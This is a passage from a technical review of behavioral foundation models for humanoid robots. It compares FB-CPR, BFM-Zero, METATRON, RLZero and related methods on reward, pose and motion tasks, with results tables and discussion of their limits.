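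On the two-legged walker, plain FB's performance depended heavily on its training data. It scored 52 per cent of the specialists' return after training on a log from the RND explorer, but only 19 per cent when it collected its own data. Tirinzoni and colleagues doubt that RND could produce a useful log for the humanoid. Training for variety alone didn't work either. Under METRA, a method that trains policies to differ from one another, the humanoid learned to fall down and lie still in different positions, which satisfied the training objective very well.

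### Learning from recordings of people

FB-CPR, short for forward-backward representations with conditional policy regularization, narrows the search with motion capture. The training set holds 8,902 recordings from a public collection called AMASS, about 29 hours of people walking, greeting, dancing and doing housework. The recordings contain the body's positions but not the commands that would produce them, so the agent still has to find those through practice. Training repeats these steps:

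1. The program turns an eight-frame stretch of a recording into a task vector by averaging B over its frames, as FB does with any demonstration.
2. The policy practises in 50 copies of the simulator. Of its task vectors, 60 per cent come from recordings, 20 per cent from single states it has visited, and 20 per cent are random.
3. A network called the discriminator receives a body state together with a task vector. It learns to output a number D close to 1 if the state comes from the recording behind that vector, and close to 0 if the policy produced the state while following the vector.
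4. Another network, Q, estimates how much of a bonus, log(D / (1 − D)), the policy will collect from now on.
5. The program updates F and B as in plain FB, and adjusts the policy towards actions with a higher value of F·z + αQ.

If the discriminator can't distinguish the policy from the recording, D is 0.5 and the bonus is 0. The bonus is 2.2 when D is 0.9 and −2.2 when D is 0.1. The constant α, set to 0.01 and scaled by the typical size of F·z, determines the weight of human likeness relative to the task.

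The discriminator needs the task vector as an input because even a human-looking walk is wrong when the vector stands for crawling. When the researchers removed this input, the agent became worse at following recorded movements, but its reward scores stayed about the same.

They also removed F·z from step 5, which left an agent that only imitated and did worse on rewards and on recorded movements. Practice also mattered, since an offline version of FB trained on all 30 million transitions that an FB-CPR agent had collected performed far worse than FB-CPR.

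The task vector has 256 entries. With 32 or 64, the agent never learned the hardest movements, such as cartwheels and backflips. With 512, B collapsed and scores fell. The researchers attribute this mostly to network and batch sizes they had chosen for shorter vectors.

### What an operator writes

One of the paper's prompts asks the humanoid to walk with its left hand up:

r = [1 < vx² + vy² < 1.5] × [left wrist height > 1.2]

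Each bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. Here vx and vy are the pelvis's horizontal velocities, so the first condition requires a speed between 1 and about 1.2 metres per second, and the second requires the left wrist to be more than 1.2 metres above the ground. The operator has to know which measurements are available and choose sensible thresholds, but doesn't have to mention legs, balance or direction.

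A program then labels 100,000 states from the agent's own practice with this reward and averages their B vectors, giving much more weight to high rewards. Since this reward is always 0 or 1, the result points in the same direction as a plain average of B over the states that meet both conditions, so those states work like the frames of a demonstration. If the sample contained none of them, the average would be zero and the agent would receive no instruction.

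Target poses work the same way as goals in plain FB. To copy a movement, the agent receives a new vector at every step, computed from the movement's next frames.

Many of the test rewards penalize forceful actions, but the task vector can't encode that penalty because B describes only states. The researchers instead rely on what the agent learned from the recordings to keep its movements calm.

### Scores on rewards, poses and movements

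Tirinzoni and colleagues tested the agent on 45 rewards, 50 target poses and 990 recordings kept out of training. They counted a pose as reached if the body came within a set distance of it at any moment in a 300-step episode, and a recording as followed only if the body stayed close to it throughout.

On the rewards, the agent achieved 61 per cent of the return of TD3, which the researchers had trained separately for each reward. It reached the target pose in 48 per cent of attempts, compared with 98 per cent for the specialists. It followed 83 per cent of the held-out recordings, compared with 94 per cent for specialists trained on one recording each. It also followed 83 per cent of the training recordings, so unfamiliar movements from the same collection were no harder for it.

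The researchers report that, on average, the agent achieved 73.4 per cent of the specialists' performance. Four of the seven relative scores in this average are for following recordings, where the agent did best. Weighting rewards, poses and recordings equally would give about 68 per cent.

Agents that accept fewer kinds of request were not clearly better. Goal-TD3, which takes only a target state, reached the target pose in 44 per cent of attempts but followed 91 per cent of the held-out recordings. ASE, an earlier method that also learns from motion capture and can be given rewards, reached 22 per cent of the poses and earned about 70 per cent of FB-CPR's return.

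The average for rewards hides large differences between tasks. The table gives each method's return as a percentage of the specialists'. The planner from the earlier comparison searches with the simulator's true dynamics.

| Type of reward | FB-CPR | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | 89 | 82 |
| Walking and running | 87 | 102 |
| Sitting, lying and other ground poses | 71 | 88 |
| Moving with the body held low | 67 | 100 |
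| Raising the arms | 57 | 36 |
| Crawling | 48 | 54 |
| Spinning | 40 | 85 |
| Jumping | 38 | 74 |
| Handstand | 16 | 1 |

Target poses showed a similar pattern. The agent always reached about a dozen of them, mostly standing or crouching, but never reached 16 others, including push-ups, handstands and most ways of sitting or lying. The specialists reached 15 of those 16 in most attempts, so the body was capable of those 15. In several seated and lying poses, the agent earned about 60 per cent of the score for closeness but never succeeded, so it must have settled slightly off the requested pose.

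Enlarging the model from 25 million to 288 million parameters and changing its layers to suit the greater depth raised its relative score on rewards from 61 to 72 per cent and its success on poses from 48 to 66 per cent. Success on held-out recordings barely changed, from 83 to 84 per cent, but the agent followed them more closely.

### Twelve seconds or half an hour

In the earlier comparison, FB-CPR took about 12 seconds to handle a new reward and run its episode, including 7 seconds to label the states. The planner took at least 30 minutes but scored 17.8 per cent higher.

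The planner is slow because, before each action, it simulates 256 possible plans, each 32 steps long, and repeats this ten times with improved plans. Over a 300-step episode, that adds up to almost 25 million simulated steps. FB-CPR's entire training took 30 million steps. The 12 seconds don't include that training, but it happens only once, whereas the planner must run its simulations again for every episode.

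The planner looks only about one second ahead. That is enough for walking, where it slightly outscored the specialists, but may be too little to get into a handstand. It succeeded in 73 per cent of attempts at target poses, more often than FB-CPR, but spent less time close to the pose. Tirinzoni and colleagues suggest that it couldn't hold a pose because its plans took account of position but not velocity.

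The larger FB-CPR model averaged a return of 179.9, against the planner's 178.5, so on this test the planner's half hour of search no longer produced a better average score.

### What fifty people saw

Return measures how well a movement fits the reward formula, but the formula may not capture what the operator had in mind. The researchers therefore showed 50 people pairs of videos, one of FB-CPR and one of the specialist, in random order. For reward tasks, the raters read a written description of the task, then judged whether each agent had done it and which one moved more like a human.

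The raters found the two agents about equally successful on the reward tasks, although FB-CPR's return was much lower. Some of the gap in return must therefore come from differences that the raters didn't notice or didn't count as failure. They considered FB-CPR more human-like in 83 per cent of cases and the specialist in 4 per cent. On target poses, the figures were 69 and 6 per cent, but the paper is unclear about which agent the raters judged more successful there.

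The comparison favours FB-CPR on naturalness, because the specialists were trained without human movement data. It doesn't test whether FB-CPR looks more natural than other methods that use motion capture. Raters also sometimes called FB-CPR more human-like on tasks they thought it had failed, so natural movement doesn't show that an agent is doing what its operator asked.

### How the recordings shape a request

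The recordings give the agent a motion prior, a built-in preference for some movements over others, which helps when a reward leaves things out. The paper's prompt for running is [vx² + vy² > 2], which rewards any speed above 1.4 metres per second, in any direction. A person can walk that fast, and a policy could satisfy the formula by moving sideways. TD3 found completely unnatural solutions to vague rewards like this one, while FB-CPR moved straight ahead, probably because most people in the running recordings do.

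The agent also responded differently to two prompts that a single pose could have satisfied. One specified standing with the right ankle above 0.5 metres, and the other above 1.2 metres. The agent lifted its foot only as far as each prompt required.

FB-CPR also did fairly well on combined tasks, achieving 74 per cent of the specialists' return on nine rewards for walking forward with the arms in different positions. The researchers also blended task vectors directly. Some blends of "run" and "raise the left hand" made the humanoid run with its left hand up, but the researchers judged these blends from videos and gave no scores.

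But the same preference can make the agent worse at some tasks. During training, the policy maximized F·z + αQ, and the operator later chooses only z. Because α is fixed in the weights, an operator who wants an unusual movement cannot make human likeness count for less. Performance can change abruptly from one crawling task to another. When asked to hold a crawling position face down, with its spine at the lower of two heights, the agent scored 32 per cent more than the specialist. It scored only 8 per cent of the specialist's return when asked to crawl quickly, still face down, with its spine at the greater height.

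These scores could reflect either a pull towards human movement or a lack of practice, since an agent guided by the recordings also spends less time on movements that people rarely make. Removing the recordings would not enable the agent to crawl. In tests that Jajoo and colleagues report, plain FB and three other methods without FB-CPR's regularization scored between 26 and 86 on the face-down crawling position, compared with 192 for FB-CPR. The agent can also do more than replay the recordings. Tirinzoni and colleagues ran it with random task vectors and found that most of the resulting movements did not closely match any recording.

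An agent can also move naturally while failing to follow its objective. When the task was to walk with both hands at medium height, ASE walked naturally but held them high. On the standing tasks, it achieved 96 per cent of the specialist's return when both hands had to be high, but 4 per cent when both had to be at medium height. It could plainly control its arms, so it was failing to follow the objective rather than lacking the skill. FB-CPR averaged 33 per cent on the medium-height task, but its five training runs differed by more than that average. Some runs apparently learned to follow the objective and others did not, so an operator would have to test the particular model in use.

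### Requests the humanoid cannot take

Tirinzoni and colleagues acknowledge that FB-CPR performs poorly on requests for movements unlike those in the recordings, especially movements on the ground. It also sometimes moves unnaturally, particularly when falling or standing.

Other requests are impossible because the agent senses only its own body. An operator can ask it to walk forward, but not to walk to a door or around a table, since neither appears in its input. It can't pick up a parcel either. When preparing the training data, the researchers removed recordings that involved objects. They suggest giving the agent camera images or other information about its surroundings, but warn that it might then have to plan or adapt at run time.

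## BFM-Zero, the same method on a physical humanoid

Meta Motivo's humanoid exists only in a simulator. *BFM-Zero* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025, presented at ICLR 2026) adapts Meta Motivo's training method, FB-CPR, for the Unitree G1, a physical humanoid robot with 29 motorized joints. The team, from Carnegie Mellon University and Meta, included some of Meta Motivo's developers. As with Meta Motivo, the operator can specify a reward, a pose or a movement, and the task vector has 256 entries.

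### Training for a body with limited senses

The G1 measures the angle and speed of each joint, how fast its pelvis is rotating and which way is down. These 64 numbers don't include its height or walking speed. The policy receives these measurements along with the readings and actions from the previous four steps. During training, F, B and the other networks that guide the policy also receive 463 numbers from the simulator, such as the height of the pelvis and the velocity of each body part. Because B has this information, an operator can ask for a walking speed that the robot can't measure directly.

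No simulator matches a real robot exactly, so Li and colleagues varied the simulated physics during training. They changed the masses of body parts by up to 5 per cent, shifted the torso's centre of mass by up to 2 cm, varied the friction, added sensor noise and pushed the robot. The recent history gives the policy clues about current conditions. For example, if a command moves a leg less than usual, the policy can respond as it learned to with a heavier leg. Grigsby and colleagues' agents needed a similar source of information to adapt in their rearranged grids.

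The simulated G1 practised for 192 million steps, or about 44 days of movement, spread over 1,024 copies. Its examples of human movement came from 40 recordings totalling 2.4 hours, compared with 29 hours for Meta Motivo.

### Penalties that the task vector cannot change

A physical robot can damage itself or behave unpredictably near the limits of its joints. Li and colleagues therefore added a network, Q_R, that estimates the future penalties for undesirable movements. In training, the policy favours actions with a high value of:

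F·z + αQ_D + βQ_R

Q_D is FB-CPR's estimate of human likeness, and the constants α and β are 0.05 and 0.02. The penalty weights are 10 for the joint limits, 4 for rolling the ankles, 2 for slipping feet, 1 for contact between body parts, 0.4 for tilted feet and 0.1 for abrupt changes of action.

The operator chooses only z, while the penalties and their weights stay as they were in training. If the operator asks the robot to fold its arms, F·z favours bringing the arms together, but the penalty for self-contact works against it. The operator can't reduce that penalty, or outweigh it by multiplying the reward by 1,000, because the program rescales every task vector to the same length. The operator can add penalties to the reward function if they depend on the robot's state. The built-in penalties also give the robot some protection from careless requests, although they only discourage movements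 and don't prevent them.

In simulation, training without the penalties made little difference to the scores and even improved some. On the physical robot, the policy trained without the penalties was highly unstable. It used large control inputs that the simulator had modelled poorly, and it placed its feet less precisely. Li and colleagues conclude that simulation scores can't always predict performance on the real robot.

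### Scores in simulation

To measure how much the adaptations reduced performance, the researchers trained and tested an idealized version in which the policy received the full simulator state and the physics never varied. For motions and poses, the error is the length of the vector of 29 joint-angle errors, in radians, averaged over time. For rewards, the score is the average return on 24 tasks, with a maximum of 500.

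| Model and test | Motion error | Return on rewards | Pose error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idealized version | 1.07 | 299 | 1.03 |
| BFM-Zero, varied physics | 1.10 | 222 | 1.14 |
| BFM-Zero, second simulator | 1.08 | 207 | 1.10 |
| BFM-Zero, second simulator, unfamiliar motions and poses | 1.03 | – | 1.47 |

BFM-Zero was 2.47 per cent worse than the idealized version on motions, 25.86 per cent worse on rewards and 10.65 per cent worse on poses. The two versions differ in both the robot's information and the test conditions, so the comparison doesn't show which change caused the losses. Li and colleagues suggest that the loss was largest on rewards partly because many of them are given only when the robot closely meets a condition, so small errors greatly reduce the score. They also suspect that varied physics makes reward inference less reliable.

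Moving the policy to the second simulator, MuJoCo, changed each score by less than 7 per cent. The researchers also tested it there on 175 motions and 10 poses from AMASS, a collection they hadn't used to train this model. The error was slightly lower than before on the motions and a third higher on the poses. They warn that comparing these scores directly may be misleading, because the two sets contain different kinds of movement. For example, a gentle walk may be easier to copy than a dance, even if only the dance was in the training data.

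### Tests on the robot

The same policy then ran on a physical G1 without further training. Li and colleagues tried several kinds of request:

- **Motions.** The robot copied walking styles, dances, fighting moves and sports. It also followed movements that a program had extracted from ordinary videos, despite gaps and errors in the extraction.
- **Poses.** Given one target pose after another, the robot moved smoothly between them. When a target was physically impossible, it settled into a natural pose close to it.
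- **Velocities.** Rewards asked it to walk forwards at 0.7 metres per second, move sideways or backwards at 0.3, or turn on the spot.
- **Heights.** Other rewards asked for each wrist to be low (0.6 to 0.8 metres) or high (above 1 metre), or for the pelvis to drop into a crouch or a sitting position.
- **Combinations.** A weighted sum of an arm reward and a walking reward made the robot walk backwards with its arms raised.

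The researchers describe these tests as qualitative, and the evidence is mainly videos and photographs. Li and colleagues also say on the project page that the reward formulas shown are illustrative and that the real ones included soft constraints and regularization terms, so an operator who copied only the published formulas might get different behaviour.

Li and colleagues measured the error on six motions performed by the real robot. It averaged 1.14, 42 per cent higher than the 0.80 for the same motions in simulation with varied physics. The error for fast walking was 1.29 instead of 0.79, while one of the dances was only slightly worse than in simulation. They call the overall difference acceptable and put it at 0.0117 radians per joint, apparently by dividing it by the 29 joints. But the error is the length of a vector, so the divisor should be the square root of 29. Calculated that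 way, the root-mean-square error per joint rose from about 8.6 degrees in simulation to 12.1 on the robot, a difference of 0.06 radians. Part of the increase may come from the starting pose, which was random on the real robot.

The robot also recovered from kicks, hard pushes and being pulled to the ground. After one strong shove, it took several running steps, slowed down and returned to the requested pose, standing with its arms out, while the task vector stayed the same. Lindahl (2025), in the Carnegie Mellon article *CMU, Meta Develop New Framework That Allows Humanoids To Learn Independently*, reports that the team hadn't had to train this response. That is true of the particular sequence of steps, but training did include pushes, and many episodes began with the robot falling. The article describes household and industrial use as a future aim.

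### One reward, several behaviours

Reward inference is partly random because the program works from a random draw of 400,000 states from the agent's practice. A second draw contains different states and produces a different task vector. The difference is usually slight, but it can be large if few states earn a reward. For example, if one state in 100,000 meets the operator's condition, a draw contains about four such states, and the task vector depends heavily on which four they are.

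Li and colleagues repeated the inference using a reward for a low left wrist and a high right wrist. They show five of the resulting poses, and all five satisfy the reward. The legs differ slightly between poses, and the right arm is in a clearly different position in the last one. The researchers present this variation as an advantage because one reward gives access to a range of good solutions.

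An operator may see this variation as a fault. The reward doesn't specify where the right elbow should go, so its position depends on the random draw. The arm might clear a shelf beside the robot in one pose and hit it in another. A test covers only one task vector, and entering the same formula the next day may produce a vector that nobody has tested.

Some of the variation was harmful. In simulation, a reward for walking slowly forwards produced fairly consistent scores across repeated inferences and episodes, but with a reward for standing still, a few instances scored very badly. Li and colleagues suspect that varied physics had made the sampled states more random, so a small sample was more likely to lead to a bad inference.

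The source of the states also affects performance, so the sample is in effect a second input alongside the reward formula. In further simulation tests, the researchers drew the states from the human recordings instead of the agent's own practice. This raised the average return, especially for walking forwards, backwards and sideways, but the agent's own practice gave better results for turning, crouching and walking with a low pelvis.

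An operator can avoid the randomness of inference by saving a task vector that has passed its tests and reusing it. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud, 2026) describes a way to collect a variety of such vectors. It searches the task vectors of a frozen model, sorts the resulting behaviours into a grid, for example by how a walking robot's feet touch the ground, and keeps the best-scoring vector in each cell. An operator could then choose a variant by its description, and perhaps switch to one that spares a damaged leg. The paper tests the search only on simulated bodies, such as a walker and an ant in a maze. Each run needed 200,000 trial episodes, so the method is better suited to advance preparation than to quick changes of plan.

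### Searching for a better task vector

When the inferred vector doesn't work well enough, a program can look for a better one by trial and error while the policy's weights stay the same. For a single pose, Li and colleagues used the cross-entropy method:

1. The program starts from the task vector that B gives for the target pose.
2. It draws many variations of this vector and runs the frozen policy with each of them in a simulator.
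3. It scores each run by the task reward minus penalties.
4. It centres the next round of variations on the best vectors and repeats the process.

The researchers tested this by having the robot stand on one leg with a 4 kg load fixed to its torso, far more than the 5 per cent variation in mass during training would normally add to a body part. With the original vector, the physical robot lost its balance and hit something within 5 seconds. They then ran the search in simulation for less than two minutes, with an added reward for keeping the right foot more than 15 cm off the ground and avoiding unintended contact. With the new vector, the physical robot kept its balance for more than 15 seconds. Searching for a sequence of vectors also reduced the tracking error by about 29 per cent for a leap on a floor with different friction.

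Only the first attempt with the load was zero-shot. The second used the same network weights, but it depended on practice runs for that task and on a simulator that represented the new conditions well enough. If the robot picked up an object of unknown mass, someone would first have to estimate the mass, or the search might find a good vector for the wrong load. The BLS method of Tu and colleagues, by contrast, adjusts the task vector without practice runs.

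Such a search can show whether a failure comes from the policy or from inference. Li and colleagues trained versions of BFM-Zero with task vectors of different lengths. The average return on rewards rose from 214 with 32 entries to 307 with 512, then fell to 252 with 1,024. On selected tasks where the 1,024-entry version had done badly, searching for a better vector made it match or outperform the 32-entry and 256-entry versions. So the policy could perform those tasks, but inference had failed to find the right vector.

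### Asking for a change in the joints

Random changes to 256 numbers are an awkward way to move a hand a few centimetres. Swaminathan, Sood and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Jacobian Steer*, propose changes to the joints instead and calculate which change of task vector would produce them. The group, which does not include BFM-Zero's developers, used its frozen policy in simulation. For a small change Δu in the 29 joint targets, the corresponding change in the task vector is:

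Δz = Jᵀ(JJᵀ + λ²I)⁻¹Δu

J is a table of how strongly each joint target responds to each entry of z, I is the identity matrix, and λ keeps Δz small where the joints barely respond. The program adds Δz to the current vector and runs the policy with the result. The policy still chooses every movement, so it can keep the robot balanced while the hand moves. The program simulates 1,024 candidates, uses the best one for 20 steps, then searches again.

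The researchers set three tasks that BFM-Zero's rewards can't express, because B receives information about the robot's body but not about objects or contact forces. The robot had to climb over a hurdle, lift a shutter and pass under it, and open a door while holding a cube. The table gives the number of successes in ten runs:

| Task | Search over z | Direct corrections to the joints | Latent Jacobian Steer |
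|---|---|---|---|
| Hurdle | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Shutter | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Door with cube | 6 | 0 | 10 |

Searching over z kept the robot coordinated but couldn't place its hands precisely enough under the shutter. Correcting the joints directly fixed the hand placement but upset the robot's balance, and in the best of those runs it crawled under the shutter on its torso and did not stand up again.

A second experiment allowed retries and tested each candidate under varied friction, mass, motor strength and delay. Latent Jacobian Steer succeeded in all 30 runs, and the ordinary search over z succeeded in 22, up from 7 before. Many of the earlier failures therefore came from unlucky searches rather than the policy's limits. Both methods need exact information about the simulated objects and the ability to restart from saved states, so neither can steer a physical robot in real time.

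### New ground, objects and bodies

BFM-Zero, like Meta Motivo, can't take requests that refer to its surroundings. It also describes the robot's state relative to the direction the robot is facing, so an operator can't ask it to face north. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *P-BFM*, gave a G1 a depth camera and trained its policy on simulated slopes, stairs and obstacles. The group includes BFM-Zero's first author, so this work continues the project and isn't an independent check. B receives no information about the ground, so "walk forwards" produces the same task vector on stairs as on a flat floor, and the policy uses the camera to adjust the robot's steps.

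The researchers found that the task vector alone wasn't enough. The robot tended to drift off course, or to step on the spot in front of an obstacle. It could still walk, but it had stopped following part of the request. They therefore added separate inputs for heading and horizontal velocity. In simulation, they tested the robot on unfamiliar motions over seven types of ground and pushed it to see whether it could recover and resume the motion:

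| Policy | Average heading error | Recovered after a push |
|---|---|---|
| UFO, a related policy without a camera | 28.9° | 16.6% |
| P-BFM without the heading input | 14.6° | 39.5% |
| P-BFM without the velocity input | 6.3° | 42.9% |
| P-BFM | 6.7° | 61.4% |

UFO had no camera view of the ground, and its scores partly reflect that. The physical G1 climbed stairs, reached target poses on uneven ground and stepped over a block after a kick, but Wang and colleagues give no success rates for these tests.

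*I-BFM* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026), which BFM-Zero's first author co-wrote, extends the possible rewards to objects. It adds a box's position and its contact with the hands to the state that B receives, so an operator can reward moving the box to a target. A longer task needs a separate reward for each phase, such as approaching, lifting and putting down, and a program switches between the resulting task vectors. In simulation, the robot succeeded in 94 per cent of attempts at carrying the box, 75 per cent at pushing it and 70 per cent at kicking it. When the researchers knocked the robot down halfway through carrying, it still succeeded in 89 per cent of attempts, compared with 1 per cent for a rival method that plans each movement. In physical tests, using a 0.7 kg box in a room with a motion-capture system, the robot carried, pushed and kicked the box and retried after a failure, but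 the paper again gives no success rates for the physical robot.

Outside groups have also used BFM-Zero's representation on other robots. Training such a model normally takes more than 100 hours on a graphics processor, and a model trained for a different body can't use its task vectors. In *CrossBFM*, Do, Phuong and colleagues (2026) kept BFM-Zero's B frozen and trained a new network to give the same task vector when another humanoid performs the same movement. They then trained a policy for each robot to follow those vectors, which took about 10 more hours. The method worked for motions, poses and rewards on three humanoids, and they report that they also verified it on physical robots. Their results support the claim that BFM-Zero's task vectors are useful, but they don't test its original policy, because each new robot has its own policy.

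## Text and code that set a robot's goals

BFM-Zero's policy takes a task vector of 256 numbers, which a program has to compute because no operator could write it by hand. METATRON, a controller for the same physical robot, the Unitree G1, instead takes positions and times, such as a point that the right hand should reach in half a second. In *METATRON*, Tessler, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained this policy at NVIDIA and froze its weights. They control it with short programs, called skills, that set its targets at every control step. A person or a language model can turn a request in ordinary language into coordinates for the robot by writing a skill.

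### Filling in the rest of a movement

METATRON builds on a training method that Tessler, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *MaskedMimic*, developed for simulated characters. The policy learns to complete a movement from fragments:

1. A first network, the tracker, learns by reinforcement learning to copy recorded human movements. It receives the complete target poses, along with simulator information that a real robot would lack.
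2. The training program hides random parts of a movement and gives the rest to a second network, the student. The student may receive only the left hand's position one second ahead.
3. The student moves the body in the simulator. For each state it reaches, the tracker, which still has the whole movement, computes the action it would take there.
4. The training program adjusts the student to bring its actions closer to the tracker's.

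A fragment usually fits several movements. For example, if the robot could pass a pillar on either side, a student that averaged the two routes would walk into it. The student therefore also uses a random vector, which selects one of the possible movements. In the physical tests, the researchers set the randomness to zero.

METATRON's operator can combine several kinds of goal:

- positions or orientations for the torso, hands and feet at up to five future times
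- a body pose, wherever the robot happens to be
- a walking velocity
- a few example poses that suggest a style, such as crawling

Training included each of these half the time, so all 16 combinations were equally common. The policy can also take as input boxes that describe a piece of furniture. A request to METATRON can leave parts of the body unspecified, whereas a goal in OGBench has to be a complete state. *Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) used similar masking for another physical humanoid controller.

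### From a thumbstick to a footstep

Suppose an operator steers the G1 with a game controller and sets a speed of 1 metre per second, straight ahead. When the policy received only a velocity and a heading, it sometimes took small, rapid steps, which wasted energy and were unsafe on the physical robot. The steering skill therefore adds targets for the feet. For walking straight ahead, it places each foot relative to its normal position under the torso:

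forward = A × cos φ

height = H × max(0, −sin φ)

The angle φ marks the foot's place in its cycle, and the left foot is half a cycle away from the right. H is 8 cm. The reach A and the number of cycles per second, f, depend on the speed v:

A = 0.75 × (0.13 + 0.065v) metres

f = 0.83 + 0.93v, up to a maximum of 2

At 1 metre per second, A is 14.6 cm and f is 1.76. If the right foot is at the start of its cycle, the skill produces these targets, in centimetres from the torso's present position:

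| Time from now | Torso forward | Left foot forward | Left foot height | Right foot forward | Right foot height |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 10 | 3 | 7 | 17 | 0 |
| 0.2 s | 20 | 29 | 6 | 11 | 0 |
| 0.3 s | 30 | 44 | 0 | 16 | 1 |
| 0.4 s | 40 | 44 | 0 | 36 | 8 |
| 0.5 s | 50 | 39 | 0 | 61 | 5 |

The targets specify that the left foot swings forward and lands, and then the right foot does the same. The policy takes these targets and outputs commands for 29 joints 50 times a second. It also controls the knees, arms and balance, which the targets don't specify. The policy can work with approximate targets, such as the left foot's, which slides back 5 cm after landing.

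To make the robot sit, a program sets only three fixed target points, one for the torso above the seat and one for each foot just in front of the seat. The policy makes the robot turn and step as needed. If the robot falls and its torso drops below 65 per cent of its upright height, another program replaces the current goals with a target height for the torso. It restores the old goals once the torso rises above 90 per cent.

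### Reaching for a point and withstanding a push

In simulation, Tessler and colleagues compared METATRON with systems in which one network generates a complete reference movement and another, SONIC, makes the robot follow it. One system used ARDY, which generates whole-body movement and accepts hand targets. Another used a simpler generator of walking movements, with or without a separate calculation for the arm.

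The reaching test had 54 targets at different heights and at distances of up to 1.8 metres, so the robot sometimes had to walk. It succeeded if it held its wrist within 10 cm of the target and stayed upright. In the push test, the robot walked forward at 1 metre per second and received a shove lasting a tenth of a second. It passed if it was upright eight seconds later. All figures are percentages:

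| System | Targets reached | Upright while reaching | Upright after 400 N | After 600 N | After 1,000 N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METATRON | 83 | 100 | 100 | 62 | 75 |
| ARDY and SONIC | 39 | 82 | 100 | 17 | 0 |
| Walking generator, arm calculation and SONIC | 28 | 81 | – | – | – |
| Walking generator and SONIC | 0 | 87 | 75 | 25 | 0 |

METATRON's advantage in reaching came from moving the whole body. The advantage was largest for high targets, where the robot has to counterbalance its arm, and low ones, where it has to bend at the hips. All the systems had an average error of about 6 cm on the targets they reached. The researchers trained a separate METATRON policy for these tests, without the synthetic examples of getting up that they used to train the physical robot's policy. They caution that the comparison covers complete systems, so it doesn't show which design choice caused the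 difference, and that the rise from 62 to 75 per cent doesn't mean the robot copes better with harder pushes.

In another, much harder test, the robot had to walk to a point without the steering skill's foot targets while being pushed every one to two seconds. At 400 N, METATRON arrived in 33 per cent of attempts and an adapted version of MaskedMimic in 28 per cent, a difference within the margin of error. At 600 N or above, every version arrived in fewer than 10 per cent of attempts.

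The physical G1 used one set of weights to walk, get up from several positions, sit on a sofa and pick up an apple under remote control. The researchers give no success rates for these demonstrations.

### Programs that a coding agent revises

A person writes the first version of a skill, and for getting up and shaking hands that was enough. If the movement has visible faults, such as hesitant steps, the person describes them to a coding agent, a language model that can write and run programs. The agent then works through a cycle:

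1. It builds a set of simulated trials, for example with different chairs and angles of approach.
2. It analyses recordings of people doing the task and fits a simple rule to what they have in common.
3. It runs the new program with the frozen policy and scores the result.
4. It finds the trials that failed, changes the program and tries again.

The coefficients in the steering rule came from this process. Only the program changes, so the agent can improve how a task is done without affecting the policy's other abilities, but it can't add abilities the policy lacks.

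Tessler and colleagues say the foot targets markedly improved walking, especially on the physical robot. But they don't report scores from before and after a revision, or compare the agent with a human programmer. The results for reaching and pushes measure METATRON as a whole, not the agent's contribution.

A reviewer can check a rule like this with a calculator. At 2 metres per second, A is 19.5 cm and f has reached its maximum of 2. The target for the foot on the ground then moves back relative to the torso at an average of 1.56 metres per second. The torso moves forward faster than that, so the foot would have to slide along the floor at about 0.44 metres per second to stay on target. The policy may cope with this, but the reviewer knows to test it at that speed.

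### RLZero, which turns a sentence into pictures first

Sikchi, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLZero*, convert a sentence into a task vector without anyone writing a program or a reward for the task. The policy is an ordinary FB agent. Its operator types a phrase such as "walk like a human", and three steps follow:

1. **Imagine.** A video model generates 32 frames of the robot doing what the phrase describes.
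2. **Project.** The generated frames may show impossible poses. For each one, a program finds the most similar real image in the agent's log, comparing short runs of frames so that speed counts as well as posture. It then looks up the joint positions and velocities recorded with that image.
3. **Imitate.** The program averages B over these recorded states, as FB does with any demonstration, and the policy runs with the resulting task vector.

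This takes about 25 seconds, most of it spent searching the log. GenRL, an earlier method that uses the same kind of video model but trains a new policy for every phrase, takes three to five hours.

Averaging discards the order of the frames, so "wave, then bow" and "bow, then wave" would produce nearly the same vector, and the policy would have no instruction about which to do first. A METATRON skill could specify the order by setting one group of targets after the other.

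The researchers tested 25 phrases on four simulated bodies, with five runs each. No reward formula existed for phrases such as "strut like a horse", so GPT-4o, a language model that accepts images, compared pairs of videos and chose the one that fitted the phrase better. One video in each pair came from a baseline agent trained on a reward that measured how closely each image matched the phrase. RLZero won 83.2 per cent of these comparisons and GenRL 76.8 per cent. Three other agents that learned from image or video rewards won between 40 and 51 per cent.

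A win means only that RLZero did better than the baseline, which may have done badly. The judge can also be wrong, and the researchers cite other work that found up to 79.3 per cent agreement with human judgements. They chose the phrases partly because their small video model could depict them, so an operator's own phrases might work less well. RLZero won all five comparisons for making the walker run like a human, but only two of five for making the cheetah lie down.

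Some failures occurred because the video model couldn't properly depict the walker kicking, or a stick figure raising a hand while standing still. In other cases, the search matched the background instead of the body, or confused the walker's head with its similar-looking legs. An operator can spot both kinds of failure by looking at the frames and their matches before the robot moves.

The researchers also trained a small network to convert the phrase directly into a task vector, without the pictures. On the walker, this version won 65.7 per cent of its comparisons with the baseline, while the full method won 91.4 per cent. It also leaves the operator with no pictures to inspect.

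### Three routes from a person to a policy

An operator can write the target or reward by hand, have a language model write it, or use a policy trained on language. To write it by hand, as with Meta Motivo's reward prompts, the operator must know which measurements are available and what values are sensible.

A language model can supply that knowledge, but someone has to check its work. Swaminathan and colleagues used one to turn descriptions of their three humanoid tasks into measurements and scores. For lifting the shutter, the program could require a minimum height and enough upward support from the robot. The researchers then watched the resulting movements and corrected any definitions that allowed unintended outcomes. Rickenbach, Lee and colleagues (2025) warn in *DEMONSTRATE* that when language models formulate control problems, there is often no principled way to detect invented content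 before the robot acts. In their method, the language model only converts the task description into a vector, and the mathematical objective comes from demonstrations of related tasks. They say this makes it possible to check for such errors in advance.

The third route needs no translation at run time. The MaskedMimic policy accepts text commands directly, alone or with targets for parts of the body. Vision-language-action models, such as Physical Intelligence's π*0.6, are trained to turn camera images and written instructions into robot actions. *A Survey of Behavior Foundation Model* notes that most vision-language-action models control stable machines, such as arms or wheeled humanoids, while behavioral foundation models have to keep a whole body balanced. The survey also describes a combined system in which a language model breaks a request into subtasks for a lower-level controller.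 *OMG* (2026) presents another combined system, which turns language or audio into reference movements for a humanoid to follow.

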